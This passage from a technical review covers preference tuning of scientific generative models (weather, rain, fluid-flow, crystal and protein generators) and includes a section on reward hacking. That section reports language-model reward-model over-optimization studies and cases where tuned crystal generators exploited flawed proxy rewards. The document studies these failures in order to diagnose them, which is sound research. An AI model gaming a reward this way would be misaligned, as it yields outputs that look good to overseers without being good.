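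The tests of individual components are more useful to someone adapting the method. When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad samples, rewards collapsed almost at once. Training also collapsed when the sampling model copied the trained model after every iteration, so they used a running average of the trained model's parameters instead. Since $v_{\text{old}}$ drifts along with the trained model, the penalty $\gamma^2\|d\|^2$ has a moving reference. After the start of training, no term in the published algorithm refers to the original fitted model, so a team tuning a forecasting model would probably want to add a KL penalty or a supervised anchor.

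*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts the approach to generators that predict the average velocity over an interval instead of the velocity at one moment. These generators can sample in very few steps, which would be an advantage when each preference update requires hundreds of long forecasts.

### Matching the method to the model

The choice between pairs and groups usually depends on how hard it is to score an output. DPO suits a fixed set of laboratory comparisons. If a program can score a forecast against stored radar data in a second, the group methods can use fresh samples, and they keep some information about the size of each error, which pairs discard. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the general drawbacks of online training: it is less stable, every update needs new samples, and several large models may have to fit in memory. Scientific models need less of that memory when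 a short program replaces the reward network.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Feedback | Fresh samples during tuning? | Suitable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-probability of each output | Pairs | No | Token sequences, such as proteins and molecule strings |
| Diffusion-DPO, FlowDPO | Noise or velocity errors | Pairs | No | Atom positions and continuous fields |
| MolFORM's mixed DPO | Position errors and probabilities of atom types | Pairs | No | Molecules with types and positions |
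| EPO's ranked lists | Velocity errors | Ranked lists | Yes, as EPO uses it | Sets of protein shapes |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | Log-probability of each output | Scores for a group | Yes | Token sequences |
| GRPO | Log-probability of each token, or of each noisy sampling step | Scores for a group | Yes | Token sequences, and flow models with a noisy sampler |
| DiffusionNFT | Velocity errors only | Scores, converted to a 0–1 scale | Yes, from a slightly older model | Continuous fields, though tested on images |

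## Tuning forecasts over many time steps

One-step fitting always starts a forecasting model from a true state. In a rollout, the model runs on its own output, so every step after the first starts from a state that contains the model's errors. Fitting never included such states. A preference stage can run the whole rollout, compare the final state with what really happened, and adjust the model accordingly.

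### What one-step fitting misses

Let $e_k$ be the size of the error after $k$ steps. As a rough model, suppose each step multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds a new error $\delta$:

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + \delta, \qquad e_0 = 0 .$$

The one-step loss measures only $\delta$, because fitting starts from the true state, where there is no earlier error to multiply. This can favour the wrong model:

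| | Error at step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A ($\delta = 1$, $a = 1.1$) | 1.0 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 |
| Model B ($\delta = 1.2$, $a = 1$) | 1.2 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

Model A scores better in one-step fitting, but model B's error after 20 steps is less than half of A's, so B scores better under a reward based on step 20.

A reward is also convenient because it is only a number, so the program doesn't have to compute derivatives through twenty runs of the model, the rule that defines a heatwave, or a separate ocean simulation.

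The drawback is that training uses a single score to adjust many steps. Suppose each day of a 15-day forecast adds an independent amount to the final score, with the same variance each day. The correlation between one day's contribution and the total is then $1/\sqrt{15}$, or about 0.26, so training will often penalize a good day because other days were bad. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame is called *credit assignment*.

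Three systems from 2026 approach these problems differently:

| | ReAl | WeatherCraft | FitzRoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Strict, but with a frozen regressor | Likelihood-trained | Likelihood-trained |
| Forecast | Fluid flow, ten frames per step | Global weather, one day per step | Hourly US rain, up to 24 hours ahead |
| Candidates per start | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Reward | Squared error at the end of the rollout | Overlap with observed temperature extremes | Rain in roughly the right place and amount |
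| Update | DiffusionNFT | GRPO | Leave-one-out REINFORCE |
| Safeguards | Penalty for leaving the reference model, supervised anchor | KL penalty, clipping | KL penalty, supervised anchor |

### ReAl: scoring the end of the rollout

ReAl runs four rollouts from each starting state, each with different noise. Each rollout covers five blocks of ten frames. The reward is the negative squared error of the fifth block. ReAl converts this reward to a weight between 0 and 1, much as DiffusionNFT does. All five blocks of a rollout get the same weight, so the method does not try to find the block where a forecast went wrong.

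Xu and colleagues add the two safeguards that DiffusionNFT lacks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}} + 0.01\,\mathbb{E}\big\|v - v_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2 + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\hat r - r\big\|^2 .$$

The term with $v_{\text{ref}}$, the velocity of the frozen refiner, acts as a KL penalty. The last term, the supervised anchor, compares the refiner's correction $\hat r$ with the true residual $r$ at that point in the rollout.

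Besides protecting the fitted model, this anchor also trains the refiner to correct states that a rollout has already pushed off course. In the fitting stage, the refiner learned only corrections that start from true states. This is ordinary supervised training on new data, so it could reduce long-range errors without any ranking.

ReAl's update formula also makes the two stages harder to distinguish. DiffusionNFT moves the model towards or away from its own samples, but ReAl's printed formula uses the true residual as the target. Taken literally, the formula would move the refiner towards the right correction after a good rollout and away from it after a bad one. In the written description, a high reward encourages the corrections made in that rollout, which is more consistent with using the model's own samples as the target.

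Compared with the regressors alone, the complete system lowered the average RMSE by 34.3% in the first block and 45.4% in the twentieth. Those figures include the refiner's contribution, so isolating the effect of the preference stage requires comparing the refiner before and after alignment. The table gives the RMSE in block 20 (frames 191 to 200) for two of the four regressors, the Fourier neural operator (FNO) and a pretrained transformer called DPOT. FSI is a dataset of fluid–structure interaction.

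| Regressor and dataset | Regressor alone | With refiner | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO, Cylinder | 0.0572 | 0.0492 | 0.0406 |
| FNO, Controlled Cylinder | 0.0584 | 0.0590 | 0.0444 |
| FNO, FSI | 0.9538 | 0.1232 | 0.0510 |
| FNO, Foil | 0.0798 | 0.0455 | 0.0285 |
| DPOT, Cylinder | 0.0679 | 0.0574 | 0.0400 |
| DPOT, Controlled Cylinder | 0.0643 | 0.0510 | 0.0404 |
| DPOT, FSI | 0.0738 | 0.0494 | 0.0399 |
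| DPOT, Foil | 19.5792 | 0.3616 | 0.0803 |

DPOT on Foil is the most extreme case. Between the first and last blocks, error grew 1,360-fold with the regressor alone, 44.5-fold with the refiner, and 10.9-fold after alignment. The refiner accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the final error by a factor of 54, and alignment cut it by a further factor of 4.5. In the other seven rows, alignment lowered the refiner's error by 17% to 59%. The gains from alignment reflect the whole preference stage, including the anchor. They also extend well beyond the training horizon, since the reward used no frames past frame 50.

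The results were weaker for a third regressor, a U-Net. Alignment lowered the refiner's block-20 error by only 6% to 9% on three datasets. On Foil, the complete system was worse than the U-Net alone, with an error of 0.0363 against 0.0278. Alignment also didn't fully remove the error that the refiner had added to FNO on Controlled Cylinder, where the block-5 error was still 0.0246, against 0.0229 for FNO alone.

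### Which reward works best

Xu and colleagues repeated the alignment on Controlled Cylinder with different rewards. These are the resulting RMSEs:

| Reward | Block 1 | Block 5 | Block 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refiner only) | 0.0093 | 0.0243 | 0.0331 |
| Squared error in block 1 | 0.0082 | 0.0223 | 0.0314 |
| Squared error in block 5 | 0.0084 | 0.0200 | 0.0273 |
| Squared error in block 10 | 0.0087 | 0.0210 | 0.0269 |
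| Kinetic-energy error in block 5 | 0.0084 | 0.0208 | 0.0273 |
| Frequency error in block 5 | 0.0085 | 0.0210 | 0.0275 |

The best reward horizon matched the test horizon each time, as the example of models A and B would suggest. Scoring only the first block improved block 10 about a quarter as much as scoring block 10 did. Choosing a slightly wrong horizon does little harm, though. Scoring block 5 improved block 10 almost as much as scoring block 10 did, and it needs rollouts only half as long.

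Rewarding a physical quantity didn't reliably reduce the error in that quantity. The frequency error compares how the sum of the whole field oscillates over time. Using it as the reward gave a frequency error of 56.1 in block 10, while using squared error in block 5 as the reward gave 55.0. Even in block 5, where the frequency reward was computed, using squared error in block 1 as the reward gave a very slightly lower frequency error, 35.1 against 35.3. The kinetic-energy reward gave the lowest kinetic-energy error in blocks 5 and 10, but by less than 1%.

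Three quite different rewards on block 5 produced almost the same model. The rankings may agree because a rollout that scores well on one measure tends to score well on the others. Much of the improvement could also come from the anchor, which all these runs share. A run with the anchor but without the reward would separate these explanations, but the published ablations don't include one.

After alignment, the error energy in the highest fifth of frequencies in block 1 fell from 106% of the true flow's energy in that band to 88%, while low-frequency errors barely changed. Xu and colleagues interpret this as recovered fine detail. Part of the drop could instead come from the model producing weaker fine detail, since a squared-error reward favours shrinking whatever the model can't predict. Shrinking can't explain the whole drop, because a forecast with no fine detail would have an error of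 100%. If a forecast's fine detail has correlation $\rho$ with the truth, its error is at least $1 - \rho^2$ of the true energy, so an error of 88% requires a correlation of at least 0.35. In block 10 the error was 108% even after alignment, so removing the finest detail from that forecast would have reduced its error.

### WeatherCraft: hits, misses and false alarms

Li and colleagues used the preference stage for a different purpose. They wanted WeatherCraft to predict where temperature extremes would occur, and they measured this with the *critical success index* (CSI):

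$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}} .$$

If a heatwave covers 100 grid cells and the forecast covers 100, with 50 cells in common, the CSI is $50/150$, or 0.33. A perfect forecast scores 1. Cells where no heatwave was forecast and none occurred don't count, so large areas of ordinary weather can't inflate the score.

The researchers tuned two separate copies of the model. On land, a warm extreme is a run of at least three days with temperatures above the 90th percentile for the time of year, and a cold extreme is a run of at least three days below the 10th. The reward is the average critical success index (CSI) for warm and cold extremes over days 3 to 11 of a 15-day forecast.

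In the ocean task, WeatherCraft's forecasts of wind, air temperature and pressure drive TritonCast, an ocean model with frozen weights. The reward is the CSI for sea surface temperatures above the 90th percentile on days 3 to 10. The CSI changes in jumps as grid cells cross the threshold, so it gives no useful gradient, but GRPO requires only the final score and the token probabilities.

### Sharing credit between the days

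To avoid giving every day the same advantage, as plain GRPO does, Li and colleagues grow each group of forecasts as a tree. It begins with two versions of day 1. Each version continues to day 3 and splits in two on day 4, and each of those splits again on day 7, which gives eight complete forecasts. The days between two splits form a segment. The advantage of a segment $v$ is

$$A_v = \frac{\bar R_v - \bar R_{\text{sibling}}}{\sigma_R},$$

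where $\bar R_v$ is the average reward of all the complete forecasts that contain the segment, $\bar R_{\text{sibling}}$ is the same average for the other branch of the split, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of all eight rewards.

Suppose the eight forecasts get the CSIs below. Forecasts 1 to 4 share their first three days, as do forecasts 5 to 8. Each pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) shares its first six days.

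| Forecast | CSI | Plain GRPO, all days | Tree, days 1–3 | Tree, days 4–6 | Tree, days 7–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | +0.94 | +0.94 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| 2 | 0.18 | +0.47 | +0.94 | +0.47 | −0.47 |
| 3 | 0.22 | +1.41 | +0.94 | −0.47 | +2.36 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.94 | +0.94 | −0.47 | −2.36 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.94 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| 6 | 0.14 | −0.47 | −0.94 | +0.47 | −0.47 |
| 7 | 0.18 | +0.47 | −0.94 | −0.47 | +2.36 |
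| 8 | 0.08 | −1.89 | −0.94 | −0.47 | −2.36 |

Plain GRPO makes every day of forecast 4 less likely. The tree makes that forecast's first three days more likely, because the four forecasts that contain them average 0.18, against 0.14 for the other four. Most of the penalty falls on days 7–15, since forecast 3 had the same first six days and scored 0.22. The tree also saves computing time because the program generates shared days only once, so a group takes 90 forecast days on land instead of 120.

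The credit is still coarse, because all nine days of the last segment get the same advantage even though the score stops at day 11. The weather up to day 13 can affect whether day 11 belongs to a three-day run, but days 14 and 15 can't affect the reward. The comparisons are also noisy, since each segment after day 6 is compared with just one other forecast.

### Small gains at a small cost

Li and colleagues tested the tuned models from 128 starting dates between 2020 and 2022. The weather error is the RMSE over all 69 variables, in standard deviations.

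| | Before tuning | Plain GRPO | Tree GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ocean task** | | | |
| CSI | 0.5561 | 0.5576 | 0.5598 |
| Sea surface temperature error (°C) | 0.3849 | 0.3848 | 0.3864 |
| Weather error | 0.5029 | 0.5054 | 0.5088 |
| **Land task** | | | |
| CSI | 0.1767 | 0.1791 | 0.1822 |
| Air temperature error (K) | 3.344 | 3.359 | 3.386 |
| Weather error | 0.6027 | 0.6064 | 0.6088 |

All three columns start from the same fitted model, so the differences come from the preference stage. With the tree, the ocean CSI rose from 0.55605 to 0.55979, and the land CSI rose by 0.00554. Both gains are more than 2.3 times those of plain GRPO, but they are tiny. If a forecast marks as many cells as the observed event covers, the land gain is about eight more hits per 1,000 event cells, and the ocean gain is about three.

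The ocean task leaves little room for improvement, because the ocean model's CSI was only about 0.05 higher when driven by real weather data than when driven by untuned WeatherCraft. Tuning closed 7.38% of that gap. The tuning was also brief, with 100 updates on forecasts from 400 starting dates. In a marine heatwave in the North Pacific in August 2020, the regional CSI rose from 0.571 to 0.626, but one event is not enough to judge typical performance.

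Ordinary forecasts got slightly worse. The weather error rose by about 1% in both tasks, and the air temperature error on land rose by 1.3%. These errors are measured on individual samples, so a larger spread among the samples could explain some of the increase.

The CSI itself may account for more. Let a forecast mark $F$ cells, of which $H$ are hits, while the event covers $O$ cells, so that the CSI is $H/(F + O - H)$. Marking one more cell, where the event has probability $p$, adds $p$ to the expected hits and $1-p$ to the expected denominator. Over a large area, this raises the CSI whenever

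$$p > \frac{\text{CSI}}{1 + \text{CSI}} .$$

For a CSI of 0.18, the threshold is about 15%, so the reward favours predicting a heatwave in a cell where the chance is 20%, even though that prediction will be wrong four times out of five. This might suit a warning system, but it makes temperature forecasts less accurate.

The comparison between the two versions of GRPO is less clear than the factor of 2.3 suggests, because they also weight tokens differently. The coarse tokens, which describe the largest weather patterns, get 1/7 of the total weight in the tree version but only 1/21 in the plain one. The tree version also lost more of the fitted model's accuracy. In the ocean task, both versions gained about 0.63 points of CSI for each point of extra weather error, so the tree version may simply have given up more accuracy for more CSI at the same rate. The land results are better evidence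 for the tree version, which gained 0.91 points of CSI per point of error there, compared with 0.65 for plain GRPO.

Li and colleagues cite one other forecaster tuned with GRPO, FAKER-Air, which Kang and colleagues describe in *Real-Time Long Horizon Air Quality Forecasting via Group-Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). FAKER-Air predicts regional air quality and computes its rewards class by class.

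### FitzRoy: rain in nearly the right place

The CSI is harsh on small displacements. If a forecast shower misses the real one by a single cell, it scores zero, the same as a forecast of no rain. FitzRoy's reward avoids this by using the *fractions skill score* (FSS), which compares neighbourhoods instead of single cells. For each cell $i$, let $f_i$ be the fraction of the surrounding square where the forecast exceeds a given rain threshold, and $o_i$ the same fraction for the radar data. Then

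$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i^2 + o_i^2)} .$$

A perfect match has an FSS of 1. If a shower fills one 1-km cell and the forecast places it $d$ km too far east, the FSS with squares 25 km wide is $1 - d/25$ for shifts up to 25 km and 0 for larger shifts. A 5-km shift, for example, scores 0.8.

On its own, the FSS encourages too much rain. Suppose that half of the neighbourhoods on a map will have 20% coverage and the other half none, and the model can't tell which are which. If it forecasts the same coverage $c$ everywhere, the score is

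$$\frac{2c\,\bar o}{c^2 + \overline{o^2}},$$

where $\bar o = 0.1$ is the average observed coverage and $\overline{o^2} = 0.02$ is the average of its square. This is highest at $c = \sqrt{0.02}$, or about 14%, although the true average is 10%.

Sener and colleagues therefore combine the FSS with the *frequency bias*, the number of cells forecast above a threshold divided by the number observed above it. The ideal value is 1. Frequency bias doesn't measure location, so a forecast with the right number of cells in the wrong state would still score 1, but the FSS penalizes that error. The reward uses both scores at thresholds of 0.25, 2, 8 and 16 mm per hour.

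FitzRoy's encoder carries a compressed description of the atmosphere forward hour by hour, and a separate decoder turns the description for any hour into a rain map, which isn't fed back into the model. The preference stage tunes only the decoder and scores each map separately, so it can't train the encoder to stop errors from building up. The decoder draws a map by starting with every token hidden and filling in a few at a time, and credit for the map's score is shared among these steps rather than among forecast hours.

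The supervised anchor in FitzRoy's loss is the cross-entropy of the true tokens. Sener and colleagues updated only part of the network, mainly its normalization parameters and the layers that read the atmospheric description. Tuning took 1,152 GPU-hours, while fitting the decoder took 9,216 on older GPUs.

The preference stage improved the decoder's CSI and FSS throughout the 24 hours, with the largest gains for heavy rain. The anchor probably explains little of this improvement because, unlike ReAl's anchor, it repeats the kind of example the model had already fitted, and the preference stage was far shorter than the fitting stage.

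Some improvement in the FSS was to be expected because it was part of the reward, so Sener and colleagues also tested thresholds and neighbourhood sizes that the reward hadn't used. The model improved on these too, and some of the gains for heavy rain were even larger. This is good evidence that the model didn't just learn to push rain across the four thresholds in the reward. The evidence is less independent than it looks, though, because the CSI, the FSS and the other scores in the test all improve when the model predicts rain above a threshold in about the right place.

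FitzRoy's comparisons with other forecasting systems test the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of tuning. It matched or beat the US weather service's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh model (HRRR) on nearly all measures. Part of its advantage comes from an existing forecast it takes as an input, the National Blend of Models, but it still matched or beat HRRR without that input. In the Texas floods of July 2025, FitzRoy predicted extreme rain 19 hours ahead, while HRRR underpredicted it even at six hours, but this doesn't show how the untuned decoder would have done. Sener and colleagues did compare the tuned and untuned versions for Hurricane Milton in 2024. Both produced realistic maps, and the tuned one captured several of the observed features better.

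FitzRoy predicts heavy rain slightly too often, and it overpredicted the Texas rainfall a little. The FSS favours errors in this direction, but the frequency bias was low before and after the preference stage, so there is no clear sign that tuning caused the problem. Sener and colleagues argue that in an extreme event, overprediction is better than underprediction because it keeps emergency services alert.

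## Reward hacking

The preference stage raises the reward, including any part of it that is mistaken. A proxy reward can be accurate on nearly everything the fitted model produces and still fail during tuning, because tuning changes what the model produces.

### How tuning amplifies errors in the proxy

Let the proxy be $\hat r = r + e$, where $r$ is the true quality of an output and $e$ is the proxy's error. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective is then

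$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}\; e^{e/\beta} .$$

Tuning therefore raises an output's probability as much when the proxy overrates it as when it is good. Suppose a learned potential, a neural network that predicts energies, is exact for 999 of every 1,000 crystals from a generator and predicts an energy 1 electronvolt per atom too low for the other one. If the crystals are all equally stable and $\beta$ is 0.1 electronvolts, tuning multiplies the odds of the overrated crystal by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its share of the output from 0.1% to 96%. Before tuning, a check of 100 random samples would miss the problem nine times out of ten.

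The potential is most likely to make large errors on kinds of crystals that were scarce in its training data. A generator fitted to known materials rarely produces such crystals, so the potential looks reliable until tuning begins.

Ordinary random noise does less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_r$ and $V_e$. An output that scores $s$ above average on the proxy is then better than average by

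$$s\,\frac{V_r}{V_r + V_e} .$$

If quality and error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Under this formula, quality always rises with the proxy score. In the experiments, quality eventually fell as the proxy score rose, so the errors must have been of a different kind from those the formula assumes.

### The over-optimization curve

To measure the fall without paying human raters, Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxies on the labels, and tuned a language model on each proxy without a KL penalty. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward gained by reinforcement learning followed

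$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. The whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a team that watches only the proxy has no sign that it should stop.

The other method they tested was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve is $d\,(a - b\,d)$, which peaks at $a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

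Reward hacking still happens without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. This curve had half the error of a quadratic one.

The amount of preference data also limits how far it makes sense to tune. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the true gain is at most

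$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality across outputs, and $p$ is the chance that an output is a relevant answer to a given input. The data term follows because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which justifies about twice the KL divergence but raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

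In tests that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, this square-root-of-a-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The proof assumes that the qualities of different outputs are independent, so comparing two outputs gives no information about similar ones. The energies of similar crystals are related, however, so the ceiling may be too low for a physical proxy.

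### A crystal generator and five faulty rewards

All of these curves come from language models, with another model used as the ground truth. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) reports failures with a scientific proxy, but not a curve. The researchers used GRPO to tune OMatG, a likelihood-trained generator. OMatG places the atoms with a noisy flow and chooses the element of each atom in a single random draw. The probability of that draw is known exactly, so the update can directly change which elements the generator uses. Earlier work on this kind of generator had frozen the choice of elements or influenced it indirectly.

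The reward depends on the *convex hull* of stability. For any mix of elements, the hull gives the lowest energy that known compounds can reach, alone or in combination. A crystal above the hull can release energy by breaking up into those compounds, while a crystal below it would be more stable than any of them. If few compounds of those elements are known, the hull is *sparse*, and a mediocre crystal can look stable because there is little to compare it with. Prakash and colleagues relaxed each structure, letting its atoms settle into a nearby low-energy arrangement, and then computed its energy with a learned potential called UMA.

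They went through five rewards that failed before they found one that worked:

| Reward | What the tuned generator produced | Why it scored well | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little movement during relaxation | Structures that barely moved but had implausible energies | Movement says nothing about energy | Reward low energy |
| Low formation energy (the energy of the compound relative to its elements) | Strongly bound fluorides, far above the hull | Strong bonds don't help if a competing compound is more stable | Reward energy relative to the hull |
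| Energy relative to the hull, with no limit below it | Lithium–oxygen compositions far below the hull | UMA errs there, and the hull is sparse | Stop the reward from rising below the hull |
| The limited hull reward, plus a leftover geometry term | Compounds of oxygen or fluorine with one other element | Sparse hulls are easy to match | Give no score if the hull has fewer than 12 reference compounds nearby |
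| The same approach with no score on sparse hulls | Pure elements in new packings | Unscored structures never lose probability | Give single-element structures the lowest reward |

The formation-energy run shows that a model can score well on a proxy without achieving the proxy's purpose. The share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium from 1% to 73%. The median formation energy reached a very favourable −2.31 electronvolts per atom, but the median structure was 1.08 electronvolts per atom above the hull, the worst of the runs compared.

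The last failure came from a repair in which Prakash and colleagues left structures on sparse hulls out of the group average and gave them an advantage of zero. They had reasoned that stability claims about such structures are unreliable rather than wrong. GRPO lowers the probability of structures that score below their group's average, so it never lowered the probability of the excluded ones. During training, the share of structures on sparse hulls rose from 19% to 58%, and almost all of the increase was pure elements.

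One example is magnesium in a face-centred cubic packing instead of its usual hexagonal one. This form is close in energy to ordinary magnesium, and no reference structure has the same packing, so the benchmark counted it as a new material. The team ran twenty of these packings through the evaluation code of MatterGen, another crystal generator, and the code accepted sixteen as stable, unique and novel. Tuning can also create this behaviour in a model that did not show it before. A second generator, fitted to a database about twenty times larger, had no single-element structures among its successes before tuning and 104 per 1,000 samples afterwards.

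### How much of the gain is real

The benchmark, LeMat-GenBench, counts how many of 2,500 generated structures are metastable, unique and novel. A structure is metastable if its energy is at most 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull.

| Version | Successes | Single elements among them | Compounds | Share of successes on sparse hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | 329 | 21.7% |
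| Tuned, no penalty for single elements | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | 437 | 63.4% |
| Tuned, lowest reward on all sparse hulls | 841 (33.6%) | 1 | 840 | 3.6% |
| Tuned, final reward without its creativity term | 982 (39.3%) | 20 | 962 | 14.1% |
| Tuned, final reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | 1,134 | 23.5% |

Without the single-element penalty, tuning nearly tripled the success rate. But of the 603 additional successes, 495 were repacked elements and only 108 were compounds.

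The final reward does much better, but it shares several parts with the benchmark. Its creativity term rewards structures for being unique and novel, which are two of the benchmark's three requirements. Prakash and colleagues therefore removed that term and still got 39.3%, up from 13.4% before tuning, which is about 80% of the full gain. Some of the remaining terms discourage repeated compositions, which probably helps with uniqueness. The creativity term added 156 successes, but by the shares in the table, about 130 of these are on sparse hulls, where the stability claims are weakest.

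The reward and the benchmark also overlap in how they measure stability. The benchmark requires at least two of three learned potentials to agree, and one of the three is UMA. Both the reward and the benchmark take their hulls from the same reference data. Novelty is the fairest of the three tests, because the reward compared structures only with the generator's training set, while the benchmark compares them with about 5.3 million structures.

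Density functional theory (DFT), which computes energies from an approximate quantum-mechanical treatment of the electrons, was the only check that no reward had used. On hulls with enough reference compounds, DFT agreed with UMA about metastability for 63 of 67 structures, with an average difference of 0.016 electronvolts per atom. Only 22 of the 67 came from the final model, and for those DFT agreed on 20, with an average difference of 0.026. The 20 include a cobalt–holmium compound that both methods put over the limit, although UMA put it just over, at 0.101, and DFT put it at 0.283. The check makes it unlikely that the gain consists mainly of errors in UMA, though 22 structures are a small sample.

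Two other results make the gain look more modest. The share of structures that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%. And although tuning produced many more plausible candidates close to the hull, the number that met the stricter requirement of being stable, not just metastable, went from 8 to 7 out of 2,500.

A comparison with a second generator, Chemeleon2, suggests that a reward's weaknesses depend on the model it tunes. Chemeleon2's own reward does not depend on the number of elements. In its own pipeline, single elements made up only 1% of the successes, because a frozen decoder chooses the elements and rarely picks just one. When Prakash and colleagues used the same reward to tune OMatG, which chooses elements directly, the share was 4.1% with relaxation before scoring and 7.5% without. A team that borrows a published reward should therefore test it on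 its own generator.

### Gaming a score computed from real measurements

Scoring against ground truth avoids the prediction errors of a proxy, but the score may still leave out something important. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *SynCast*, show this for likelihood-trained diffusion models that forecast rain up to three hours ahead from radar images. When they used the critical success index (CSI) as the only preference, the CSI kept improving. But the models did this by forecasting rain over wider areas, which raised the *false-alarm ratio* (FAR), the share of forecast rain cells that stay dry:

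$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} .$$

Suppose it rains in 80 cells of a map.

| Forecast | Cells forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Wide | 115 | 60 | 20 | 55 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The wide forecast adds 55 cells, and it rains in 20 of them, or 36%. As with WeatherCraft's heatwaves, the CSI rewards adding fairly unlikely cells, here any with a chance of rain above 29%. The wide forecast therefore ranks higher, although almost half of its rain area stays dry. Every number in this ranking is correct, so better radar data wouldn't help.

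Optimizing FAR alone has the opposite fault. A forecast of rain in only the one most certain cell would usually have a FAR of zero but miss the other 79. FitzRoy addressed this kind of problem by including a frequency-bias term in its reward. SynCast instead uses two preference stages in sequence, the first for FAR and the second for CSI.

For each input, the fitted model draws several forecasts, and a program adds their average as another candidate. At each forecast time, the program picks the best and worst frames, then joins the best frames into a winning sequence and the worst into a losing one. It does this separately for FAR and CSI. Building the sequences this way gave slightly better scores than ranking whole forecasts. But a stitched sequence may jump between different versions of a storm, and the jumps would not affect either score because both are calculated frame by frame.

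The first stage is ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the FAR pairs. The second stage uses the FAR-tuned model as its reference model and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(M_{\text{CSI}} - \alpha M_{\text{FAR}}\big) .$$

$M_{\text{CSI}}$ is the usual DPO margin for a CSI pair. $M_{\text{FAR}}$ measures how strongly the first stage favoured that pair's winner over its loser, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this correction. $M_{\text{CSI}}$ is zero when the second stage begins, so a pair starts with a weight of 0.12 if the first stage favoured the loser ($\alpha M_{\text{FAR}} = -2$) and 0.88 if it favoured the winner equally strongly ($\alpha M_{\text{FAR}} = 2$). The second stage therefore learns mostly from pairs in which a better CSI doesn't conflict with the lower FAR.

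The table gives FAR and CSI, each averaged over several rain intensities, for three radar datasets.

| Dataset | Before tuning (FAR, CSI) | Two stages of plain DPO | Two stages with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEVIR (United States) | 0.526, 0.242 | 0.511, 0.251 | 0.505, 0.251 |
| MeteoNet (France) | 0.467, 0.236 | 0.463, 0.240 | 0.461, 0.242 |
| HKO-7 (Hong Kong) | 0.495, 0.242 | 0.491, 0.245 | 0.491, 0.251 |

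Both scores improved on all three datasets after only 100 to 300 updates. Two stages of plain DPO achieved much of this improvement, and the correction added the rest. The method doesn't always resolve the conflict. When Xu, Gong and colleagues applied it to DiffCast, an existing model that combines a deterministic forecast with random corrections, FAR on the SEVIR data improved from 0.601 to 0.570, but CSI worsened from 0.235 to 0.229. DiffCast's samples vary less than the other models', so its winners and losers were more alike, which they suggest is why it gained less from tuning.

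### Proteins that look right to one proxy and wrong to another

When two proxies for the same property disagree, at least one is wrong, so comparing them helps to locate errors. *Physio-DPO* (Meng, 2026) tuned ProGen2-XL, a likelihood-trained protein language model, and scored its proteins by a structure-prediction network's confidence in the predicted fold and by an energy from Rosetta, a program that estimates how stable a folded protein is. After standard DPO, a cluster of proteins still had high confidence and high energy, meaning that the network predicted a clear fold but Rosetta rated it as unstable. If the reward had been confidence alone, training would have favoured these proteins.

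Meng attributes the cluster to DPO's disregard for the size of the energy gap, and adds a weight to each pair:

$$\lambda\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{energy gap} - 50}{10}\right) .$$

A pair with a gap of 80 Rosetta energy units gets about twenty times the weight of a pair with a gap of 20. With this weighting, the cluster disappeared. The share of proteins with a confident predicted fold rose from 83.6% under standard DPO to 92.8%, and the average energy per amino acid fell from −2.65 to −3.05.

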